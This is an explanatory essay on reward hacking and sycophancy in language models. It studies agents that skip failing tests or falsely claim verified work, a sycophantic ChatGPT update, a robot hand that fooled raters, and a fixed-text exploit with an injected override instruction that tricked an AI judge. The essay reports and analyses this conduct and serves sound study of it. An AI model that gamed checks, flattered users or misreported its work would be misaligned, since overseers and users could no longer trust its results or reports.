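# Exploiting the reward signal versus modeling the humans behind it

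## How a model's answers are scored, and who is behind the score

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by scoring their answers. A high score makes similar answers more likely in future. Developers want the score to reflect how well the model did the task, but a model can raise its score without doing the task any better. It can exploit the rule that computes the score, or what the people overseeing it believe about its work.

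Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to fix a bug. The agent changes the code and runs the project's tests, and some fail. It can mark the failing tests as skipped, so that the next run shows no failures, or it can leave the tests alone and write a closing message ("fix complete, everything verified") that leads the programmer to think they passed. Skipping the tests works on any scoring program that reads only the test results, even if no person ever looks, but the message works only on a reader, human or machine, who accepts it as true.

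Both things happen in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the research group's own work. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent severely weakened a check on its own work without permission, and in 1.8% an agent severely oversold what it had done. One agent considered fixing a set of type errors, then added a comment to the test files that switched off type checking. Another listed a sidebar link under "Verified working" although the page required a login and the agent had never logged in. The study counted this case as overselling, but not as severe.

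These figures need some care, since a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules to break. Overselling meant that a reasonable user would come away with a wrong picture when the agent's own logs held the right one, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. For the severe cases behind the 1.8%, the rubric excluded claims that the agent seemed to believe by honest mistake, but it kept invented results even where the transcript didn't show what the agent believed.

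Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested the same situation more directly in 2026. Its researchers gave models a transcript of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, while the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 gave them much less often. The researchers picked transcripts in which the original model had misled the user, so the rate of more than half applies to hard cases and is weak evidence about everyday work.

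### Policy and reward

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the base model to imitate a broad set of good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

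Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because for their purposes it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Whatever assigns the score is the *grader*. It may be a set of tests, another neural network or a person. The *grading function* is the mapping from outputs to scores that the grader implements. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $R(x,y)$ the score, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise the average score

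$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

The developer's intention appears nowhere in this formula. It can influence training only through $R$.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If a coding agent makes four attempts at the bug, and one passes the tests and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The update makes the passing attempt more likely because it is 0.75 above average, and the other three less likely because they are 0.25 below. (The algorithm also rescales these differences by the spread of the group's scores.) If the passing attempt skipped the failing test and the grader didn't detect this, the attempt still counts as +0.75, the same as a real fix would.

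### Scores from human comparisons

No program can check the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes its three steps. Developers collect human evaluations of a model's outputs, train a second network to imitate those evaluations, and then train the model to produce outputs that the second network rates highly.

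The evaluations are often comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some evaluators are volunteers, such as visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt and vote between two models' replies. Others are paid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers, engaged through data-work platforms, who select preferred answers and test the models for safety.

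The second network is the *reward model*. It gives each answer a single number, and training tunes those numbers until they predict the human choices. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two numbers. Equal numbers predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of choices will go to $a$. Nothing in the formula refers to whether $a$ is correct. Correctness matters only as far as it moved the people who chose.

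The reward model can score far more answers than any group of people could read, but it adds a second layer, on top of the human raters, between the policy and what the developer wanted. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. $R^*$ is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer, and determining it may take several experts with no time limit. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of an ordinary rater, who is usually in a hurry, misses subtle errors, and tends to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic substitute for that rater, and the only one of the three that the optimization uses.

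An answer can score well by exploiting either gap, with very different results for people. Earlier researchers trained a program to write summaries, and it scored high on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by producing barely readable text that any person would have rejected. But if confident rhetoric fools the raters themselves, the reward model will probably learn to favor it too, and a policy that exploits the reward model will then produce answers that also fool people.

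### Scores from checkable tasks

Scoring can be simpler in mathematics and programming because it doesn't need a rater or a reward model. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run the code against unit tests, which are small programs that feed the code an input and check the output. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

People are still behind the score, though, because somebody wrote the tests or built the system that wrote them. The tests capture what that person thought to check. A suite with no test for empty input gives full marks to code that crashes on empty input. The method also depends on having a verifiable truth to check against, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states. A legal memo or a piece of medical advice has no such answer key.

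### AI judges with written rubrics

To extend training to such tasks, developers have a language model grade the answers. This *AI judge* often scores them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer only an overall rating. Rubrics have since spread to tasks that do have answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone.

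*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge marks each criterion $g_k = 1$ if it finds that the criterion holds, and $g_k = 0$ if not. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

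a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rubric for the bug gives +5 if the bug is fixed, +3 if the report states which tests ran, and −2 if the report contains a false claim, and the judge reads only the report. An honest report that the bug remains earns 0 points on the first criterion, 3 on the second, and 2 for avoiding falsehood, for a total of 5 out of 10 and a reward of 0.5. A false report of success that the judge accepts earns all 10 points and a reward of 1. If the judge catches the falsehood, the reward drops to 0.3. The facts affect the reward only through the judge's findings, $g_k$.

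The choice of judge therefore matters, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the judge while keeping the rubric fixed changed the trained policy. The rubric also reflects human judgment. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), specialists graded a small sample of rewritten search queries and explained why one worked better than another. The researchers condensed those explanations into a rubric that a language model could apply, then checked it against held-out expert judgments. The experts were no longer needed after that, but their opinions continued to shape training through the rubric, which recorded only part of what they knew.

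### Four parties who may want different things

At least four parties are involved in how a model's answers are scored, so saying that a model "pleases humans" or "satisfies its overseers" leaves open who is meant.

The user is the person in the conversation, who asked for something and will act on the answer. The rater is a person whose judgments of answers were used in training. Those answers were often written months earlier for somebody else. The automated grader is the test suite, reward model or AI judge that produces the score. The developer is the company that chose the grader and has intentions, written or not, for how the model should behave. An *evaluator* is any human who judges outputs, whether directly or through ratings that train a reward model. Raters are always evaluators, and users become evaluators when they press a feedback button or when a developer trains on their reactions.

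An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 publicly exposed a conflict between these parties. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages flattery and undue agreement. But the update added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that such feedback can favor more agreeable responses, and that the update's changes together weakened the company's primary reward signal, which had been holding that tendency in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

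OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

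The people who pressed thumbs-up got an answer they liked, and the reward signal recorded their approval, as designed. But OpenAI got a model whose behavior went against the company's own Model Spec. A user who came for advice on an impulsive decision may, on reflection, have wanted a very different answer from the one they would have rewarded in the moment, and that user can be the same person who pressed thumbs-up a few minutes earlier.

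### Reward hacking and sycophancy

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking*, a set of lecture slides by Hasegawa-Johnson from the University of Illinois, describes a system that programmers wanted to stack a red brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red brick upside down. The slides connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

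Examples from language models are less tidy. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that write the expected answers directly into the program or change the tests. In the paper's first trial, an agent that lacked a software component built a replacement, and the tests passed only because of that. Telling agents not to do this made it rarer but did not end it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues, who study the problem at Anthropic, write that the industry has no general solution.

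*Sycophancy* means accommodating a user's views or self-image so much that accuracy or sound judgment suffers. A model is sycophantic if it praises a bad business plan or drops a correct answer because the user disapproved. Sycophancy becomes a form of reward hacking when the grader rewards agreement, as the thumbs-up signal seems to have done. It may earn nothing under other graders, such as unit tests, whose results don't depend on flattering the programmer.

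Developers already count some of these behaviors separately. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists skipping an existing test as a final signal of reward hacking. It also records when the agent's closing message claims passing tests but no passing run is on file, though it does not treat this as a final signal. Anthropic ran separate detectors over the training of Mythos 5.1. On a large family of coding environments, the model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and earned reward for it, in about 0.06% of episodes. On a different set of environments, its final report clearly contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of episodes.

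Counts like these classify outputs, but the same output can have different causes. An agent that skips a failing test may be repeating an edit that reward reinforced on earlier tasks, or it may represent what the grader rewards and choose its edits accordingly. An agent that writes a misleading report may be doing either of these things, but it may also represent what this particular reader has seen, predict what the reader will conclude, and choose its words to suit. The programmer ends up with the same false belief in each case, so the cause can't be identified from that belief alone.

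The difference matters in practice because locking the test files stops an agent that relies on editing them, but would do little against one that predicts what a reviewer will check. When a model games a test, tailors an answer to its evaluator, agrees with a user's mistake or misleads a rater, which of these mechanisms is at work, and what observation would distinguish them?

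## Trained habits, models of the grader and models of the evaluator's beliefs

The three mechanisms are a *trained habit*, a *grader model* and a *belief model*, which represents the beliefs of the person who will read the answer. They differ in the information they use and in what the policy computes before it answers.

A trained habit responds to the task and to whatever features of the situation accompanied reward in training, such as a test that keeps failing. It produces the response that was rewarded there. It can be written as $y = h(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt plus everything the agent has read since. Nothing in the computation represents a score or a person. The habit can still be complex, because $h$ can cover hundreds of situations and produce long sequences of competent work.

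A grader model adds an estimate, $\hat R(x,y')$, of the score that the grader would give a candidate answer $y'$. What goes in is the task plus anything the policy knows or guesses about the grading, perhaps from a configuration file or from its resemblance to exercises seen in training. What comes out is an answer with a high estimate:

$$y \approx \arg\max_{y'} \hat R(x,y').$$

The hat means that this is the policy's own estimate, which can be wrong. The policy has a grader model as long as this estimate influences what it does. It doesn't have to compare candidates one at a time, even though the formula suggests that it does.

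A belief model places a person between the answer and the verdict. Its input includes what the policy knows about an evaluator $e$: what they can see and what they already know. For each candidate the policy predicts what the evaluator will observe, $\hat o(y')$, what they will conclude from it, $\hat b_e$, and how favorably they will judge, $\hat v$:

$$y \approx \arg\max_{y'} \hat v\big(\hat b_e(\hat o(y'))\big).$$

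If the evaluator is also the grader, predicting what the evaluator will believe is one way to estimate the score, so a belief model can be part of a grader model. But a grader model doesn't need one. A policy can use the fact that long answers score well without representing anyone who likes long answers. Belief models also have honest uses. Explaining something well to a beginner, for example, takes some idea of how the beginner will understand the explanation. A policy uses a belief model to deceive when it picks an answer because the evaluator will draw a false conclusion from it.

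*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what earns reward guide its behavior. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. The definition covers models of the grader, including those that contain a model of the evaluator's beliefs, but excludes trained habits, however well the habits score.

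### How reward can shape a policy that never represents it

Reinforcement learning raises the average score, but the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the resulting policy need not be aiming at the score. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward.

The argument turns on what a training step does. In a simple version, the step changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

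$$\big(R(x,y)-\bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score of the attempts. The second factor is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely, and the first sets how far to move. (For the one passing attempt out of four in the earlier example, it was 0.75.) The score is a multiplier that the training program applies from outside. The policy never has to take it in as information, and the step strengthens whatever computation produced $y$, whether or not that computation had anything to do with scores.

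Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot drops trash into a bin. At those moments the robot's network is recognizing trash and steering its gripper, so the updates strengthen both. The network may later come to represent that the button causes updates. But thoughts about the button did not produce the earlier successes, so training has not strengthened them, and nothing in the robot's history has trained it to seize the button.

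Turner argues that training selects for everything that comes along with reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward. This answers the objection that training selects for high reward and therefore for policies that seek it. If a robot scores only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

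The argument is weaker for language models than for robots trained from scratch. A robot with random initial weights has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has already read about graders and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. If it writes "the grader probably checks only the output file" and then scores well, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the rest of what it wrote. Turner later accepted this, and now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will come to pursue reward directly.

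In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner writes that the 2022 essay answered people who expected reinforcement learning to produce reward maximizers by definition, and that exploiting loopholes in a task was never part of the dispute. This seems right, though limited. An agent can learn to hard-code the expected answers to a test out of habit, because doing so earns reward.

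Whether training produces habits or reward-seeking is then an empirical question, and *Physics of RL* (2026), by Alex Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, offers a toy model of it. At one extreme, a policy could memorize a table with a good action for every training environment and never represent reward at all. Meinke sorts attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local rules of thumb. If $p$ is the share that reason about reward, and $s_r$ and $s_h$ are the average scores with and without such reasoning, the core of the model resembles an equation from evolutionary biology:

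$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto p\,(1-p)\,(s_r - s_h).$$

Reward-seeking grows as long as it scores better than the rules of thumb, but it grows slowly if it starts out rare. At $p = 0.01$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Meanwhile, the rules of thumb improve with practice, and both approaches can eventually reach the same top score. If the rules of thumb catch up early, the difference $s_r - s_h$ disappears and reward-seeking stops growing.

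Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking. A trick that works in one project may be useless in the next, but finding out what the grader checks is useful in both, so practice in one can help in the other. In Meinke's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if the training environments were diverse enough. This holds only if reward-seeking is, on average, more skillful at the start and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve attempts that involve thinking about it, which Meinke calls unrealistic. The result is a hypothesis about language models that has yet to be tested on them.

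Good scores in training can't show whether a policy pursues reward or is made of many context-dependent habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that both kinds of policy would be expected to score very well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that two policies can behave identically in training and still lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

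### Does the behavior adapt when the payoff changes?

Debate in 2026 over how deployed models behave produced a useful distinction between *reflexes* that reward has instilled and the flexible *pursuit* of reward. The two can be told apart when the context changes which behavior would earn reward. A reflex stays the same even after the model has evidence that it no longer works, while a model pursuing reward adapts its behavior to the new situation.

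Suppose that every sandbox in training (a sealed-off computer environment where the agent works) had the same security hole, and that exploiting it always helped with the task. A policy could learn only the command that exploits this hole, or it could learn to look for holes. Either policy would look like a skilled hacker during training. On a customer's machine, the command would fail because it names a directory that exists only in those sandboxes. The policy that had learned only the command would run it again an hour later, but the one that had learned to look for holes would read the error message and try something else.

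The verbal tics of chatbots seem to work like the fixed command. For example, an AI judge might favor answers in which the model calls itself honest, presumably because whoever wrote the rubric expected users to like this. If a user tells a chatbot trained with this judge that the phrase is annoying, the chatbot might explain accurately why this user dislikes it, then use it again two paragraphs later. The chatbot evidently represents what the user thinks, but that representation doesn't control whether it uses the phrase. A policy can therefore represent a great deal about a person and still act from habit, so a representation counts as a belief model here only if it affects the output.

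Overselling may have a similar origin. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* raises the possibility that the structure of some training environments rewards an agent for looking successful, and that the tendency then carries over to real work. An agent trained this way would write "everything verified" whether the reader was easily impressed or had just asked it to stop overselling.

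If a user objects to flattery and the model merely flatters less, the habit may have weakened, or the objection may have triggered a different habit. A test for pursuit of approval has to check whether the model replaces flattery with something that suits this user, such as blunt criticism of minor points followed by agreement on everything that matters.

A model that fails to adapt may not believe what the prompt says about the grader, or it may suspect that the statement is a trap. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's belief by training it further on invented documents instead of stating the belief in the prompt. If training included both situations, a model that does adapt may have learned a separate habit for each, and it can switch between them without understanding why the payoff differs.

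The same model can also pass the test in one setting and fail it in another. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders when a coding task resembles its training environments. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, and it makes sense to treat modeling the evaluator's beliefs the same way.

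### One skipped test, three policies

The earlier example of the programmer's bug shows what the different mechanisms predict. Say the project has forty tests, and three still fail after the agent has worked on the bug. A reviewer will see the agent's closing message and a one-line summary of the test run. The agent scores 1 if the reviewer accepts the fix and 0 otherwise.

Three policies mark the failing tests as skipped. The summary then shows "37 passed, 0 failed", and each policy writes in its closing message that the run had no failures, which is true.

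One AI model always skips hard tests because training rewarded it for skipping them. It would do the same in a private project that nobody reviews.

Another agent looks for the check that determines its score. It finds past reviews in the project's history, notices that accepted fixes all had a summary with zero failures, and estimates that any way of reaching zero failures will score 1. It skips the failing tests because that takes three short edits, while a proper repair might take hours.

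The remaining policy predicts what the reviewer will conclude. This reviewer doesn't know how many tests the project has and will read "37 passed, 0 failed" as complete success, so the policy skips three tests and doesn't mention that there are forty.

All three policies produce the same output, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to change something, tell the policy about the change, and observe what it does next. The policy's weights must stay frozen during the test. If training continues under the new conditions, all three policies will probably change eventually, because new scores reshape habits too.

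| What changes | Trained habit | Grader model | Belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule: a hidden rerun of all forty tests now decides the score, and the reviewer sees the same summary as before | Skips the tests | Stops skipping and looks for whatever passes the rerun, whether a real repair or hard-coded answers | Stops writing for the reviewer if it pursues the score; carries on if it pursues the reviewer's approval |
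| What the evaluator can see: the reviewer now gets a list of skipped tests, and acceptance still decides the score | Skips the tests | Skips the tests until it gets evidence that such fixes now score 0 | Changes at once, by repairing the code or by giving an innocent reason for the skips |
| Who the evaluator is: the new reviewer wrote the three tests, and the summary and the rule stay the same | Skips the tests | Skips the tests | Expects this reviewer to notice that three tests are missing, and changes its work or its message |

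Changing the scoring rule separates trained habits from the other two mechanisms, but it does little to separate a model of the grader from a model of the evaluator's beliefs, since behavior based on either can change with the score. The other two changes separate these models because they affect only what a particular person will conclude, not the rule.

Varying what the reviewer has seen can distinguish a grader model from a belief model only if the situation is new to the policy. If training included many reviewers who saw lists of skipped tests and rejected the fix, a grader model could contain the entry "skips score 0 when the reviewer has the list", and the policy would adapt at once without representing what anybody believes. So the experimenter needs a situation that was never scored in training. For example, the reviewer might have seen the list yesterday, before the agent added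 one more skip. A belief model can handle this by combining what the reviewer saw with what has changed since, while a store of past scores has no entry for it.

An honest agent that simply repairs the code would do the same thing in every row, as would an agent acting from habit. Højmark and colleagues point out more generally that a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developer's intentions give identical outputs whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Their outputs differ only when the model believes that the grader and the developer prefer different things, so the example needs tests that are easier to skip than to pass.

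### Cases that are easy to misread

When raters mistake confidence for correctness, a reward model trained on their ratings learns the same error, and the policy then learns to sound confident. This works because real people held a false belief, but the policy may have no internal model of those people or of the reward model. The raters' error is now part of the grading function, so a policy can exploit it as it would exploit a bug in a test script.

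Suppose the raters take a course and stop making the mistake, but the reward model stays the same. Confident answers still score well because the reward model still reflects the raters' old judgments. A policy that sounds confident out of habit would keep earning reward, and so would one that accurately models the grader. A policy that predicts the raters' current conclusions to choose its words would drop the confident tone and lose reward.

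Calling the behavior reward hacking doesn't tell us which of these is happening. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a common definition that covers deception arising from optimization against a preference model built from human feedback, regardless of what the trained model represents.

A chatbot's agreement with users can misleadingly suggest that it models their beliefs. Suppose one user writes "I'm fairly sure the capital is Lyon", another writes the same about Marseille, and the chatbot agrees with both. A model of each user's beliefs could explain why its answers differ, but so could a habit of repeating the claim that follows "I'm fairly sure".

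To separate them, an experimenter can keep the wording and change the user's belief. For example, the user might report that a rival at a quiz said "I'm fairly sure the capital is Lyon", and add that the rival was talking nonsense. The experimenter can also remove the wording and keep the belief, by having the user state no view but ask for help with a poster titled "Lyon, capital of France". A policy that tracks the user's opinion would reject Lyon in the first case and go along with it in the second. This would show only that the policy represents what the user already thinks, since it can agree without predicting what the user will conclude from its reply.

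A commenter on *Physics of RL* argues that a policy could learn to interfere with the scoring process without a model of the grader. The policy could alter its own score by accident, the extra reward would make the accident more frequent, and after enough repetitions the policy would do it reliably without having planned it. Planning ahead and treating the grader as something to act on are separate properties, and a policy may have only one of them. Having a model of the grader also needn't lead to bad behavior. Meinke says in the same discussion that a reward-seeker might act well in an unfamiliar situation if it considers what a good reward model would reward there.

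A simulated robot hand is the best-known example of a deception that probably wasn't planned. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

The training method was an early version of the training from human comparisons that developers now use for chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually chose the better one within three to five seconds. They compared new clips as the policy changed.

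This loop can produce a deceptive pose without any plan. The robot moves at random at first, and in some clips its hand happens to pass in front of the object. On a flat screen this looks like a grasp, or the start of one, so people prefer those clips. The reward model then predicts higher reward for similar positions, and the policy moves the hand there more often.

The method allows for only one kind of human error, an assumed 10% chance that a person answers at random. A mistake that everyone makes from the same camera angle isn't random, so the reward model learns it as a preference.

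A rule about where to put the hand is enough to explain what the policy did. This process doesn't require the policy to represent a camera, an evaluator or a belief, though it would be hard to prove that the policy contained nothing more than the rule.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This changed what the evaluators could see, as in the second row of the table, but it does not test the mechanism, because the policy could still learn from the new feedback. A frozen copy of the policy would presumably have kept holding its hand in front of the object.

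Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a different remedy: modeling what the evaluator believes. If a person approved a clip because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, the developers can count the approval in favor of grasping the ball rather than hiding it from the camera.

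## Exploiting tests and automated judges

People rewarded the simulated robot hand because they misread a picture. Unit tests and AI judges also make errors, and a policy can exploit these errors without anyone holding a false belief, because often no person looks at the output. In these cases the policy may represent the grader, or it may only have learned a behavior that the grader happens to reward.

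### When the proxy and the true reward disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a true reward $R_1$, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy $R_2$, which training uses. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a $\pi$ and a $\pi'$ such that

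$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The proxy then prefers $\pi$, although $\pi'$ is really better.

Their example is a household robot. Its owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room at 1 point, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Training that turns the second robot into the first raises the proxy reward but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

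If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, the problem disappears as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms. It returns when the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen on nine days out of ten, and does nothing on the tenth, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. A robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all randomized policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

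Language models sample their answers, so hardly any realistic grader is safe by this standard. The standard is very demanding, though, because a single pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if training would never reach the worse one or the loss is tiny. The definition refers only to scores, so it applies equally to a policy that stumbled on an exploit and to one that worked it out.

### Fixed answers that satisfy an AI judge

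An AI judge can reward an answer with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which the judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw each question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response agreed with the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge kept accepting them, although they were only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

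The researchers then gave ten strings of this kind, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, the Qwen judge accepted them 51% of the time on average, and LLaMA3-70B accepted them 66% of the time. GPT-4o accepted about 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. A Qwen judge a tenth the size of the first accepted only 9%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response, which larger models do more. Zhao's team also found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, which fits that explanation.

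A trained habit adequately explains the collapsed policy. The judge accepts the same word on question after question, so the policy doesn't need to learn anything about the judge before it answers. Presumably, some early responses stopped after an opening phrase, the judge accepted them, and the updates made stopping there more common. The researchers later trained new judges on 160,000 graded examples plus 20,000 bare opening sentences labeled as wrong, and these judges accepted almost none of the ten strings. If the collapsed policy was acting from habit, a frozen copy would keep writing "Solution" for a new judge and get no reward, even after someone told it that the judge had changed.

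In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) exploited an automated judge without training a policy. Their "null model" is a few lines of code that return the same text for every question. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. After the benchmark's correction for length, the null model won 86.5% of comparisons, while the best verified real model at the time won 57.5%.

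The winning text imitated the format the judge reads. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two blank answers. The judge tended to pick the first of two equally good answers, and the text arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win. Texts that used ordinary persuasion, praising their own accuracy and relevance, won less than 1% of the time.

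A null model only returns fixed text, so it can't represent a grader. The researchers studied the judge's template, wrote an imitation of it, and improved the imitation with a random search that kept whichever changes worked best on GPT-4. The null model can use this exploit without the knowledge of the grading function that was needed to find it. Trial and error in reinforcement learning can similarly produce a policy that contains an exploit but no model of the grader. This process is far more likely to find "Solution" than an imitation of the template, though, so a policy that came up with the imitation by itself would be much better evidence of a grader model.

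### A model that sets its own grade

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) lets the policy grade its own outputs. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of earning the reward. The name comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centers through implanted electrodes.

They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. In the Selfgrade condition, the model wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward was based on the true score instead. In the Control condition, the reward was based on the true score and the model did not grade itself.

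A short argument predicts what should happen under Selfgrade. If honest work can earn at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per round, and the model can always award itself 1, then

$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the highest total reward the model can expect after taking an action in situation $s$, $a_w$ is the action of awarding itself full marks, and $a$ is any honest action. If honest work earns the model at most 0.2, awarding itself full marks earns it at least 0.8 more.

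On the summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The self-grades exceeded accuracy by 0.92 under Selfgrade and by 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the gap was present even when the grade earned no reward. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

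The work itself can stay so poor because the training step treats the answer and the grade as one episode. If the running average reward is 0.6 and the model grades a bad summary 0.9, the difference of +0.3 makes both the high grade and the bad summary more likely.

Africa and Ting describe a model that learns that its grade causes its reward, but the model could have produced their results without learning this. The best grade is 1 for every article and answer, so a policy can always write 1 without representing how the grade is used. Comparing Selfgrade with Honest shows that reward during training produced the extra inflation, but not whether the trained model represents that reward. An experimenter could test this by telling a frozen copy that grades above 0.5 now lose points and checking whether it stops giving them.

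### Editing tests and hunting for answers

Coding agents have more ways to cheat because they can run commands. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past evaluation records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They distinguish *grader gaming*, where a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring, from *solution contamination*, where it finds information that reveals the answer.

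On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for agents to fix, agents passed tests by commenting out the checks in 0.2% of runs and by looking up or installing newer versions of the code in 0.1%. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, agents succeeded in 4.8% of runs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These figures are lower bounds and include only cheating that worked.

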